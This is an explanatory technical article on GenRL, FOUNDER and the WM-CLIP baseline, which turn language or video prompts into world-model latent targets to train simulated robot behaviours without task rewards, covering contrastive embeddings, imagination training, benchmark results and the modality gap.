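# Mapping language and video prompts into world-model latent states to train behaviours without rewards

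## World models, vision-language embeddings and learning in imagination

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train the controller of a simulated robot. The controller, or policy, tries actions, collects a numerical reward at every step, and shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Somebody has to write a new reward formula for each task. In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run without giving the learning algorithm a reward formula. They described the task with the prompt "spider running fast", and the trained policy scored 0.86 on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is an expert agent.

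The prompt names an odd animal because the model that processes it is biased towards human actions, and the researchers found that naming the kind of body involved sometimes helps. They tuned the wording of all their prompts to suit this model.

GenRL combines two pretrained networks. The first is a world model, which learns from the robot's own recordings how the camera image changes when the motors act, but is not trained on language. The second is a video-language model, trained on a large collection of captioned images and clips. It turns a sentence into a vector close to the vectors of videos that fit the sentence, but has no information about this robot's joints or the effects of its actions. GenRL adds a translator between the two that turns the sentence into a target inside the world model, where the policy can practise reaching it. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) follows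 the same plan with a different translator.

### The problem setting

The agent receives images and outputs actions. For the robots in these experiments an action is a short list of continuous numbers, the commands to the joints. All the training material is a fixed dataset of $N$ recorded trajectories,

$$\mathcal{B} = \{(o^{j}_{0:T},\, a^{j}_{0:T})\}_{j=1}^{N},$$

where $o$ is an image and $a$ is the action that accompanied it. The recordings carry no rewards and no captions. During training the agent cannot try anything in the real environment (here, the robot simulator), and the task arrives only as a prompt, either a sentence or a short video.

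Captions are missing because they are expensive and because much robot data, such as a sequence of joint torques, is hard to describe in English.

"Without rewards" here means that nobody supplies a reward for the task. The policy still maximises a reward, but the method computes it from the prompt and the world model's states. The benchmark does have a true reward function for running, which the researchers use after training to grade the policy. Some of the recordings also come from earlier agents trained on the true rewards of particular tasks, including running, so the quadruped data contains running even though the dataset omits those rewards. For this prompt, the method has to use three words to find that behaviour in a large unlabelled collection, and then reproduce it.

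### The world model

Both methods take their world model from Dreamer, a family of agents whose third version Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described. It remains a standard reference point: *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) presents it as representative of the whole approach. GenRL's version has four parts. With $x_t$ for the image at time $t$, $s_t$ for the latent state and $h_t$ for a running memory, they are

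$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Encoder:}\quad & q_\phi(s_t \mid x_t) \\
\text{Sequence model:}\quad & h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h_{t-1}) \\
\text{Dynamics predictor:}\quad & p_\phi(s_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The encoder compresses an image into a latent state made of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. The sequence model, a recurrent network, updates its memory $h_t$ with the last latent state and action. The memory accumulates information about speed and direction, which a single image doesn't contain. The dynamics predictor uses this memory to predict a probability distribution over the next latent state before the next image arrives. The decoder reconstructs an image from a latent state.

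One loss trains all four parts together:

$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = \sum_t \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_\phi(s_t \mid x_t)\,\|\,p_\phi(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big]}_{\text{dynamics}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

In the dynamics term, $p_\phi$ is the dynamics predictor, and the notation leaves out the memory. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The dynamics term therefore penalises the difference between the state predicted without the image and the state encoded from the actual image. The reconstruction term penalises latent states from which the decoder cannot rebuild the image.

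Both terms are necessary. With the dynamics term alone, the encoder could give every image the same code, which would make prediction perfect and reduce the term to zero, but the code would carry no information about the image. The reconstruction term prevents this. Hafner's team also guarded against this collapse by splitting the divergence into two copies, one that pulls the predictor towards the encoder with weight 1 and one that pulls the encoder towards the predictor with weight 0.1. They stop penalising either copy once it falls below a small threshold.

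The original DreamerV3 encoder also receives the memory $h_t$. GenRL removes that connection, so each of its latent states describes only one image. FOUNDER keeps the original design, and its state $z_t = (h_t, s_t)$ includes the history. This difference determines what kind of target each method can derive from a prompt.

DreamerV3 also has a reward predictor, which learns from logged rewards to predict the reward for each latent state. Recordings without rewards cannot train it, so GenRL and FOUNDER leave it out.

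### Learning in imagination

The dynamics predictor is designed to work without the next image. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the DreamerV2 paper, explains that this allows behaviours to be learned from predicted sequences of states, without observing or generating images. Running a policy forward this way is called imagination. A rollout usually starts from the latent state of a recorded image. The policy picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies a new latent state, and the cycle repeats. In DreamerV3, a rollout lasts 16 steps.

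Two networks learn from these rollouts. The actor is the policy itself, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, counting far beyond the end of the rollout. Training combines the imagined rewards $r_t$ and the critic's values $v_t$ into a return, working backwards from the last step:

$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

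The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much the return relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the return is one imagined reward plus the critic's estimate of everything after it. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the sum of all the imagined rewards plus the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout. Hafner's team set $\gamma$ to 0.997, so a reward 200 steps away keeps more than half its weight. A 16-step rollout therefore covers only a small part of the rewards the policy is trained to maximise, and the critic must estimate the rest.

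The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor raises the probability of actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those whose return fell below it. A small bonus for randomness encourages the actor to explore.

In this procedure, only the reward $r_t$ has to change between tasks such as running and lying down. The world model supplies the states and the critic learns from the rewards in the same way for every task. Without a reward predictor, $r_t$ has to come from the prompt.

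### Text and video in one vector space

A prompt can yield a number because of contrastive training, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, applied to 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Their model, CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors (embeddings) of the same length. Cosine similarity compares two such vectors:

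$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Training takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. The loss pushes up the $N$ similarities that belong to true pairs and pushes down the other $N^2 - N$. For image embedding $v_i$ with its own caption embedding $u_i$, the loss is

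$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, u_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(v_i, u_j)/\tau)},$$

which is small when the right caption beats the rest of the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close competitors. A second loss of the same form makes each caption pick out its own image. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each one contained more than a billion wrong pairings. The wrong ones do much of the work: *SCOUT* (2026), which uses the same symmetric loss to find people in images from a written description, reports that the batch size on each processor mattered more than any other training parameter.

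Because the contrastive loss depends only on comparisons within a batch, adding a constant to every similarity would leave it unchanged. A similarity of 0.3 therefore has no meaning on its own, only in comparison with the similarities of other captions or images.

GenRL and FOUNDER both use InternVideo2 (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which was trained partly with a contrastive loss of this kind on about 300 million image-text pairs and 100 million captioned video clips. Its video encoder takes eight frames at a time. This is an advantage over CLIP for tasks like running, because a single frame of a robot in mid-stride may look much like one of a robot about to fall over. In GenRL, each sentence or clip embedding is a list of 768 numbers.

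### Similarity as a reward

When sentences and images share an embedding space, the simplest reward for a prompt is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the current camera image. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with CLIP and a simulated humanoid. From prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the robot learned five of eight tasks with 100% success: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. The humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg physically impossible, and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing. A single rater, one of the paper's authors, judged success from 100 trajectories per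 task, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between 100% and zero is clear.

The kneeling task shows that the method depends on how the scene is rendered and on the size of the CLIP model. The success rate was 36% with the simulator's original graphics, 91% when the researchers gave the robot and the background more realistic textures, and 100% when they also moved the camera. The robot learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model but not with three smaller ones.

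Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, treated similarity as relative. They compared the current image with the prompt and with a set of other possible goals, turned the similarities into probabilities, and gave a reward of 1 only if the prompt's probability passed a threshold. Agents trained this way learned to find and lift objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The computed reward and the true reward rose together, with a persistent gap between them. Within their training budget, the researchers saw no reward hacking, in which the computed reward keeps rising while the agent gets worse at the actual task. The prompt's wording had a large effect. "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because the captions in CLIP's training data describe pictures and rarely contain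 instructions.

Both teams found that larger models make better rewards, and Rocamonde's team expected most of the failures to disappear with scale. That may well be right for the problems with unrealistic graphics. For now, though, someone who has only a fixed set of recordings cannot change the robot's appearance, and fine-tuning the vision-language model on the robot's own videos would require captions that the dataset lacks. Mazzaglia and colleagues sought another method for this reason, arguing that without fine-tuning, similarity rewards tend to work reliably in only a few visual settings.

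A second difficulty, which scale does not solve, is that imagined rollouts consist of latent states, so a video encoder has no images to embed. Decoding every imagined step into pixels for the video-language model would provide images, but it would be slow and would add the decoder's errors to the input of a model that already performs poorly on simulator graphics.

GenRL and FOUNDER leave the video-language model unchanged and translate its output. GenRL's connector turns an embedding into a sequence of latent states, and FOUNDER's mapping function turns it into a single goal state. The reward then comes from comparing these targets with the latent states that an imagined rollout produces.

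### Test domains and the normalised score

GenRL and FOUNDER both test mainly on the same five simulated domains, four of which are locomotion bodies. Walker, which has two legs, and Cheetah, which has a long horizontal body, both move in a vertical plane. Quadruped, the four-legged robot of the "spider" prompt, moves in three dimensions. Mazzaglia's team built the fourth body, Stickman, by adding a head and two arms to Walker, giving it ten joints in total. They wanted to test boxing or a headstand without the much larger dataset that a full humanoid would need. In the fifth domain, Franka Kitchen, a robot arm opens a microwave, switches on a light, turns on a burner or slides a cabinet door. GenRL's text reports 35 tasks in total, though its table of prompts lists 34. FOUNDER's main comparison covers 19, including a kettle task in the kitchen. Both papers also try Minecraft.

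Raw returns differ too much between tasks to compare directly, so the papers rescale them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

On the Quadruped run task, a random policy earns a return of 10 and an expert earns 930, so a return of 801 gives a normalised score of $(801 - 10)/(930 - 10) = 0.86$. The same return on the task of lying down would give a score of only 0.24, because a random policy earns 750 there and an expert earns 965.

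A score of 0.86 on a locomotion task means that the average return was 86% of the way from the random score to the expert score, not that the robot ran in 86% of trials. In the kitchen, the random score is 0 and the expert score is 1, so rescaling changes nothing and the number is more like a success rate. Scores can slightly exceed 1, as GenRL's 1.02 for Walker stand does, because the expert is a trained agent whose own score is not the maximum.

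## Translating an embedding into the world model's latent states

To learn the step from an embedding to a latent state, a network needs examples of the same event in both codes, and the recordings already contain them. InternVideo2 turns any eight consecutive frames of the robot into one vector, and the world model turns the same frames into latent states. Both models have finished training by this point, so each pair costs a little computing time and no human work. Wang and colleagues write the pairs as

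$$e_t = \text{VLM}(o_{t-k:t}), \qquad z_t \sim \text{WM}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad t = k, \dots, T,$$

where VLM is the video-language model, WM is the world model's encoder and $k = 8$ is the number of frames in a clip. A clip can end at almost any frame, so the 2.5 million images in the Walker dataset yield nearly 2.5 million pairs. Mazzaglia and colleagues compute all the embeddings once, in advance, and store them with the images.

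The mapping can also be learned from captioned data. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, mention a method called LAGO that learns to turn language into latent subgoals from thousands of captioned demonstrations in each environment. Pairs collected without captions avoid this labelling but contain only video embeddings. A network trained on them never receives a sentence embedding, so text prompts need a correction. GenRL's aligner supplies this correction, and FOUNDER reuses it.

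Such pairs can be used to train a translator in either direction. GenRL's connector and FOUNDER's mapping function translate embeddings into latent states, while a baseline called WM-CLIP translates latent states into embeddings.

### GenRL's connector

Each of GenRL's latent states describes a single frame and leaves out the memory $h_t$. Mazzaglia's team compare the encoder to a tokenizer, the component of a language model that turns text into discrete codes. A clip of a running robot and the same clip played backwards contain the same eight latent states in opposite orders, so the connector has to output a sequence of states to describe a movement.

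Its loss compares that sequence with the encoder's output, frame by frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conn}} = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p_\psi(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, e)\;\|\;\text{sg}(q_\phi(s_t \mid x_t))\,\big]$$

Here $p_\psi$ is the connector's distribution over the latent state at step $t$, given the previous state and the embedding $e$ of the whole clip, and $q_\phi$ is the encoder's distribution for the actual frame. The stop-gradient operator sg treats the encoder's output as a constant during training. Without it, the encoder could learn uninformative codes that are easy to predict. The reconstruction term prevents this collapse in the world model.

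The connector is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network. It has the same architecture and settings as the part of the world model that predicts the next state, but it receives the embedding instead of an action. The embedding stays the same for all eight steps. Mazzaglia's team considered more expressive architectures, such as transformers, but chose the GRU for simplicity.

Recurrence is useful here because one embedding can fit many clips. The caption "a robot running" is true whichever foot is in front, so contrastive training does little to separate InternVideo2's embeddings of two clips that start half a stride apart. These embeddings may be almost identical even though the clips' latent states differ at every step. Since the connector conditions each state on the previous one, it can start at one point in the stride and continue from there. Eight independent predictions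 from the same embedding could mix poses from different points in the stride.

For a new prompt, the connector produces eight latent states, one for each frame that InternVideo2 reads, and GenRL takes the most probable value of each as the target. The world model's decoder can turn these states into images, so a user can watch the resulting video for "spider running fast" before spending hours training a policy, and change the wording if the video looks wrong.

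The fixed length causes a small problem with prompts that describe a position. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that the targets for such prompts often drift slightly, as if the robot were still moving, and blame this for some of GenRL's weaker results in the kitchen. They kept eight states for every prompt. Cutting the target to a single state would remove the drift, but someone would then have to decide which prompts are static.

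### FOUNDER's mapping function

FOUNDER's full state $z_t = (h_t, s_t)$ consists of a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a stochastic latent state $s_t$. Because it includes the memory, a single full state can represent a robot in mid-stride and moving fast. FOUNDER therefore translates an embedding into one state instead of eight.

The mapping function $Q_\psi$ receives the embedding of a clip and predicts the state at the clip's last frame. Two terms train it together with a small decoder $P_\psi$, which tries to recover the embedding from the predicted state $\hat{z}_t$. In the slides for their conference talk, Wang and colleagues write them as an unweighted sum:

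$$\min_{Q_\psi,\,P_\psi}\;\sum_{t}\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q_\psi(\cdot \mid e_t)\;\|\;\text{WM}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})\,\big]}_{\text{match the world model's state}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat{z}_t \sim Q_\psi(\cdot \mid e_t)}\big[-\ln P_\psi(e_t \mid \hat{z}_t)\big]}_{\text{recover the embedding}}$$

The mapping function outputs a Gaussian distribution for the memory and categorical distributions for the stochastic part, so the KL divergence has a simple formula for each. For two Gaussians of the same fixed width, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means. The world model does not change during this stage.

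Without the KL term, $Q_\psi$ and $P_\psi$ would form an ordinary autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and restore it. Any code that preserved the embedding would satisfy the training objective, so the networks could copy the embedding's numbers into the state vector almost unchanged. Reconstruction would be nearly perfect, but the resulting state would not correspond to any situation the robot could be in, so a policy could not reach it.

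An embedding summarises eight frames, but the KL term concerns only the state at the last one. With the KL term alone, the mapping function could discard anything in the embedding that does not help to predict that state, including much of what happened earlier in the clip. Wang and colleagues add the reconstruction term to keep this information while avoiding GenRL's prediction of a whole sequence. Their argument is plausible, but the memory $h_t$ already contains some of the same history, and they report no experiment without the term, so how much it contributes is unknown.

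The objective resembles that of a variational autoencoder, which also adds a KL term to a reconstruction term. In FOUNDER, the KL term pulls each code towards the state that the world model computed for that clip, whereas in a variational autoencoder it usually pulls all codes towards the same fixed distribution.

For a new prompt with embedding $e_g$, the goal state is $z_g \sim Q_\psi(\cdot \mid e_g)$. In the locomotion and kitchen domains, FOUNDER uses the mean of this distribution. In Minecraft it draws samples, so that the policy practises a wider range of behaviours. Wang's team report that pretraining on one graphics card takes about three days for FOUNDER and about five for GenRL, and attribute the difference to predicting one state rather than a sequence.

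### WM-CLIP's reversed connector

Mazzaglia's team built WM-CLIP as a baseline to test the direction of the translation. It uses the same world model as GenRL, and its reversed connector $f_\psi$ predicts an embedding from the latent state and the memory:

$$\hat{e}_t = f_\psi(s_t, h_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}} = \|e_t - \hat{e}_t\|_2^2$$

The network has four fully connected layers and no recurrence of its own. It needs $h_t$ as an input because the embedding covers eight frames and $s_t$ describes only one.

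During policy training, the reversed connector turns every imagined state into a predicted video embedding. The reward is the cosine similarity between this prediction and the prompt's embedding:

$$r_t = \cos(\hat{e}_t,\, e_{\text{prompt}})$$

WM-CLIP leaves the prompt's InternVideo2 embedding unchanged and makes the comparison in embedding space. This makes it the closest of the three methods to the plain similarity rewards of Rocamonde's team. Unlike their method, it obtains the other embedding from a latent state, so an imagined rollout needs no images.

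Li and colleagues provide evidence that avoiding images helps. Their planner for a simulated robot arm predicts the outcome of each candidate motion and compares it with a written instruction. The planner solved 17% of the test tasks when a separate model predicted outcomes as video, which was then encoded. It solved 87% when it predicted outcomes directly in the video-language model's internal representation.

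### What each direction loses

| Translator | From | To | Training target | Comparison with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector (GenRL) | One embedding | Eight states without history | Encoder's state for each frame | In latent space |
| Mapping function (FOUNDER) | One embedding | One state with history | State at the last frame, plus the embedding itself | In latent space |
| Reversed connector (WM-CLIP) | One state with memory | One embedding | InternVideo2's embedding of the clip | In embedding space |

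The reversed connector makes the easier prediction. A latent state with its memory contains much of the information in the last eight frames, and those frames determine the embedding exactly. In the other direction, more than one state can match the same embedding. An embedding may encode that a robot is running but not which leg is in front, so the connector and the mapping function have to fill in details that the prompt did not contain.

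The KL losses show what can go wrong when they do. Suppose that $n$ clips share one embedding and that the encoder assigns them the distributions $q_1, \dots, q_n$. The single distribution that minimises the total KL loss is a normalised geometric mean:

$$p^*(s) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s)^{1/n}$$

For example, an encoder might give the three values of a categorical variable probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for one clip and 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 for another. The best compromise is about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, which gives the middle value nearly a third of the probability even though it is unlikely for both clips. A target made of many such variables could describe a pose that occurs in neither clip. GenRL's recurrence limits this problem after the first step. FOUNDER has only one step, and taking the mean of the goal distribution does not separate the alternatives.

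WM-CLIP avoids this problem but loses physical detail. If InternVideo2 gives two situations the same embedding, a well-trained reversed connector does too, and the policy receives the same reward in both. The quality of the reward therefore depends heavily on the embedding model. When Mazzaglia and colleagues replaced InternVideo2 with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that embeds single images, WM-CLIP's average score fell from 0.70 to 0.30. The SigLIP version scored close to 1 when Walker and Quadruped had to stand and close to 0 when Walker and Cheetah had to run, as one would expect from embeddings of still images.

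The methods also differ in when they translate the prompt. GenRL and FOUNDER do it before the policy starts to learn, so a mistake in the target stays fixed and, in principle, a user can see it by decoding the target. WM-CLIP calls the reversed connector at every imagined step. If that network gives some unusual latent state too high a similarity to the prompt, policy training will tend to find that state and return to it. This is a reason to expect reward hacking from WM-CLIP, though comparing in latent space does not rule it out, as FOUNDER's results on running show.

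### Running as a goal state

FOUNDER represents each task with a single latent goal state, whether the task is opening a microwave or running. One state can represent an open door, and the microwave task is over once the door is open. Running has no such end point, so a robot that takes up a running pose and then stops has not done the task.

Two features let FOUNDER use a single state as the goal for a movement such as running. First, the full state includes memory, which distinguishes a robot in mid-stride at speed from one standing still in the same pose. Second, the reward depends on temporal distance, the predicted number of time steps to the goal, rather than on resemblance to it. A running robot cannot remain in the goal state, but it comes close to that state with every stride. A robot frozen in the right pose would still have to get up to speed, so it should remain several time steps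 away.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of FOUNDER that keeps the single goal state but uses cosine similarity as the reward. Averaging their scores by type of task separates the effects:

| | Standing and kitchen (9 tasks) | Walking and running (7 tasks) | Flipping (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| FOUNDER with cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| GenRL | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
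| WM-CLIP | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

One goal state is enough for standing and the kitchen tasks with either reward, but for walking and running it works only with temporal distance. Under cosine similarity, the policy performed well early in training, then got worse while its computed reward kept rising. By the end, it made running movements almost on the spot. The memory in the goal state evidently did not prevent this by itself. Wang's team suggest that comparing the policy's state directly with one goal state rewards looking like running but does not capture movement over several steps.

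Temporal distance does not make up for a state's lack of history either. When the same team replaced cosine similarity with temporal distance in GenRL, the average score on the seven walking and running tasks fell from 0.73 to 0.54. The distance predictor received only GenRL's single-frame states, in which a runner and a motionless robot in the same pose look alike. That may explain the drop, though the change also applied a reward meant for one goal to a target of eight states.

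A single state can represent running if it includes motion and the reward measures progress towards it, but the results are uneven. FOUNDER scored only 0.48 on running with Stickman, though this was the best of the methods compared. On flipping, which also has no resting point, it scored 0.97 with Cheetah but only 0.47 with Walker and 0.41 with Stickman. WM-CLIP flipped better with Walker (0.59) and Stickman (0.62), even though it has no goal state.

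### Evidence on the direction of translation

GenRL and WM-CLIP share a world model and a video-language model, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the mapping's direction. Mazzaglia and colleagues report averages of 0.80 for GenRL and 0.70 for WM-CLIP over 14 tasks with ten training runs each. The standard errors are 0.02 and 0.04, so the gap of 0.10 is fairly convincing. When Wang and colleagues reran both methods on 19 tasks with six runs each, GenRL averaged 0.60 and WM-CLIP averaged 0.57.

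Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. Wang's team added five tasks (three flipping tasks, Cheetah standing and the kitchen kettle), on which GenRL averages 0.40 and WM-CLIP 0.42. On the 14 tasks that both papers cover, the rerun gives 0.67 for GenRL and 0.63 for WM-CLIP, a gap about half as large as the original paper's on the same tasks.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the kitchen. The following averages separate it from the ten shared locomotion tasks:

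| | GenRL, original | WM-CLIP, original | GenRL, rerun | WM-CLIP, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (10 tasks) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Kitchen (4 tasks) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

GenRL leads in locomotion in both papers. The kitchen results are much less stable. Each kitchen attempt either succeeds or fails, and in the rerun GenRL's standard deviation on the sliding cabinet was 0.49 around a mean of 0.62. Six runs are too few to tell whether a difference of 0.03 between the methods is real.

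For the rerun, Wang's team collected their own Quadruped recordings because Mazzaglia's team had not released theirs, and GenRL's scores for Quadruped walking and running fell noticeably. Wang's team also implemented WM-CLIP from the description in the GenRL paper. They kept the original prompts for both baselines, so changes in prompt wording cannot explain the narrower gap.

On a separate measurement in the rerun, however, WM-CLIP did better than GenRL. Wang's team checked how well each method's computed reward ranked stored trajectories by their true return. Over seven locomotion tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.40 for WM-CLIP and 0.12 for GenRL. This correlation only loosely predicts how well a trained policy will perform. On Stickman walking, GenRL's correlation was −0.46, yet its policy scored 0.83.

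Wang and colleagues conclude from WM-CLIP's low score that the comparison should be made in the world model's state space. Their numbers support this only weakly. FOUNDER's average of 0.81 is far above WM-CLIP's 0.57, but FOUNDER also uses a different reward and slightly different prompts. With cosine similarity in place of temporal distance, FOUNDER averages 0.52, below WM-CLIP. The main evidence for using latent space is GenRL's consistent, moderate lead in locomotion.

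More recent work by Li and colleagues suggests that WM-CLIP may be a poor example of its approach. Their planner also compares predictions with the prompt in embedding space, but it needs no translator between two separate codes because they train the world model to predict the video-language model's internal vectors. These vectors, called tokens, preserve where and when things happen in a clip, and a final stage, the readout, pools them into one embedding. The planner predicts the tokens each candidate motion would produce, applies the unchanged readout and picks the motion whose embedding best matches the instruction.

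In the test tasks, a robot arm had to move one of four cubes to a named destination, with pictures and instructions that had not appeared in training. With predicted tokens, the arm succeeded on 87% of 288 tasks. When Li's team trained the same predictor to output the pooled embedding directly, success fell to 61%, although both versions solved 92% of the training tasks. They prefer tokens because the loss then applies to every part of the clip and preserves its layout in space and time. WM-CLIP's reversed connector also regresses a pooled embedding, so some of its deficit may come from the training target rather than the direction of the translation.

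The settings differ too much to settle the matter. The planner chooses among 12 motions retrieved from recorded demonstrations, so it has far less opportunity to exploit an error in the reward than a policy that trains on imagined states for thousands of steps. It also depends on a strong embedding model. When Li's team replaced the predictions with the true future clips, the success rate was 93% with the eight-billion-parameter embedding model they used throughout, 33% with a two-billion-parameter version of the same model, and zero with a CLIP-type video encoder. WM-CLIP depends on InternVideo2, whose shared space, like CLIP's, comes from contrastive training, so predicting InternVideo2's tokens more accurately might not be enough.

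## From text to latent states without captions

GenRL's connector was trained only on video embeddings, so a text prompt such as "spider running fast" gives it an unfamiliar kind of input. InternVideo2 places sentences and videos in different regions of their shared space. Contrastive training makes a sentence more similar to its own clip than to other clips, but the two vectors can still be far apart. When Mazzaglia and colleagues fed sentence embeddings straight into the connector, GenRL's average score fell from 0.76 to 0.17, not far above a random policy's score.

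### The modality gap

The name for this separation comes from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*. They took $n$ captioned images, scaled every embedding to length 1, and defined the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

For CLIP and 5,000 captioned photographs, the average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart. This limits how similar images can be to their own captions on average. The average squared distance between an image and its caption cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the two averages, and for unit vectors $\|x-y\|^2 = 2(1-\cos(x,y))$. The average cosine similarity between an image and its caption is therefore at most $1 - 0.82^2/2 \approx 0.66$, which corresponds to an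 angle of about 48°. Liang's team found the same kind of gap in models for video, medical images and protein sequences. Nobody reports the size of the gap in InternVideo2 for the robot recordings.

A small example with three coordinates shows why the gap matters for a connector:

| | Running | Lying down |
|---|---|---|
| Video embedding | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Text embedding | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

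The first two coordinates encode the content and the third encodes only whether the input was a video or a sentence. The running sentence has a similarity of 0.28 with the running clip and −0.36 with the lying clip, so choosing the more similar clip gives the right match. But the running clip is 74° from its own sentence and 69° from the clip of lying down. For a network trained on video embeddings, the right sentence would therefore be less like the familiar input than the wrong clip would. The gap in this example is 1.2, which is larger than the 0.82 above but smaller than the 1.30 that Liang and colleagues measured in a CLIP model they trained from scratch.

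The third coordinate lowers every similarity between a sentence and a clip by the same 0.36. Since the contrastive loss ignores a constant added to all similarities, it gives training no reason to remove the offset. Real embeddings come close to this picture, according to Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*. They describe the difference between an image embedding and its caption's embedding as

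$$e_x - e_y = c_\perp + \epsilon,$$

where $c_\perp$ is the same for every pair and $\epsilon$ is random noise that differs between pairs. The constant part is perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from each other, like the third coordinate above. In CLIP, its length hardly varied between random groups of 100 pairs (0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.01).

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liang's team traced the gap partly to the start of training, when the two encoders have different random weights and each maps its inputs into a different narrow cone of directions. Training can also create a gap, since a model they started with a gap of only 0.04 ended with one of 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the separation to contrastive training itself, because it persisted in a simulation without the other suggested causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal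 Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including mismatched pairs and captions that omit information.

A newer embedding model might not solve the problem, since *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes a pronounced gap as common in CLIP-like models. Liang's team shrank the gap in CLIP by fine-tuning the model at a higher temperature, but this required captioned images.

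### Adding noise during training

Image generation met the same difficulty earlier. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LAFITE*, trained a text-to-image generator on images alone. In place of a caption's embedding, the generator received the image's own embedding $v$ with random noise added:

$$\tilde{h} = v + \xi\,\frac{\|v\|}{\|\epsilon\|}\,\epsilon, \qquad h' = \frac{\tilde{h}}{\|\tilde{h}\|}, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

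The constant $\xi$ sets the length of the noise relative to the embedding. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so $h'$ lies at an angle of about $\arctan \xi$ from $v$. That is 27° for $\xi = 0.5$ and 45° for $\xi = 1$. The generator learns to produce the right image from any embedding within roughly that angle of $v$, which ideally includes the embeddings of real captions.

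The noise may rotate a video embedding by as much as the angle between videos and sentences, but it almost never rotates it toward the sentences. In 768 dimensions, noise of length 1 typically moves an embedding by only about 0.04 along the line between the two. The noise probably helps because the network learns which variation to ignore. In the three-coordinate example, every clip has 0.6 in the third position, and only noise changes that value during training. The network therefore learns to give that coordinate little weight, which helps when a sentence has −0.6 there.

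Zhang and colleagues combined noise with a direct correction for the constant part of the gap. They subtracted the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every text. In the example, this turns both the running clip and the running sentence into (0.4, −0.4, 0). They tested the two steps on models that learned to write captions from text embeddings alone and then had to caption images or videos. Both scores below measure agreement with captions written by people, on different scales:

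| Correction | Image captions (CIDEr) | Video captions (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| Subtract the averages | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Add noise in training | 87.6 | 18.1 |
| Both | 93.3 | 20.0 |

For images, noise alone recovered most of the lost performance. For video, which used a different embedding model, the two steps helped about equally.

Subtracting averages takes little computation, and GenRL could in principle do it with any large list of sentences. But all the clips in one dataset show the same robot against the same background, so their average contains that shared content as well as the video offset, and no general list of sentences has a matching average. Neither GenRL's paper nor FOUNDER's reports trying this subtraction.

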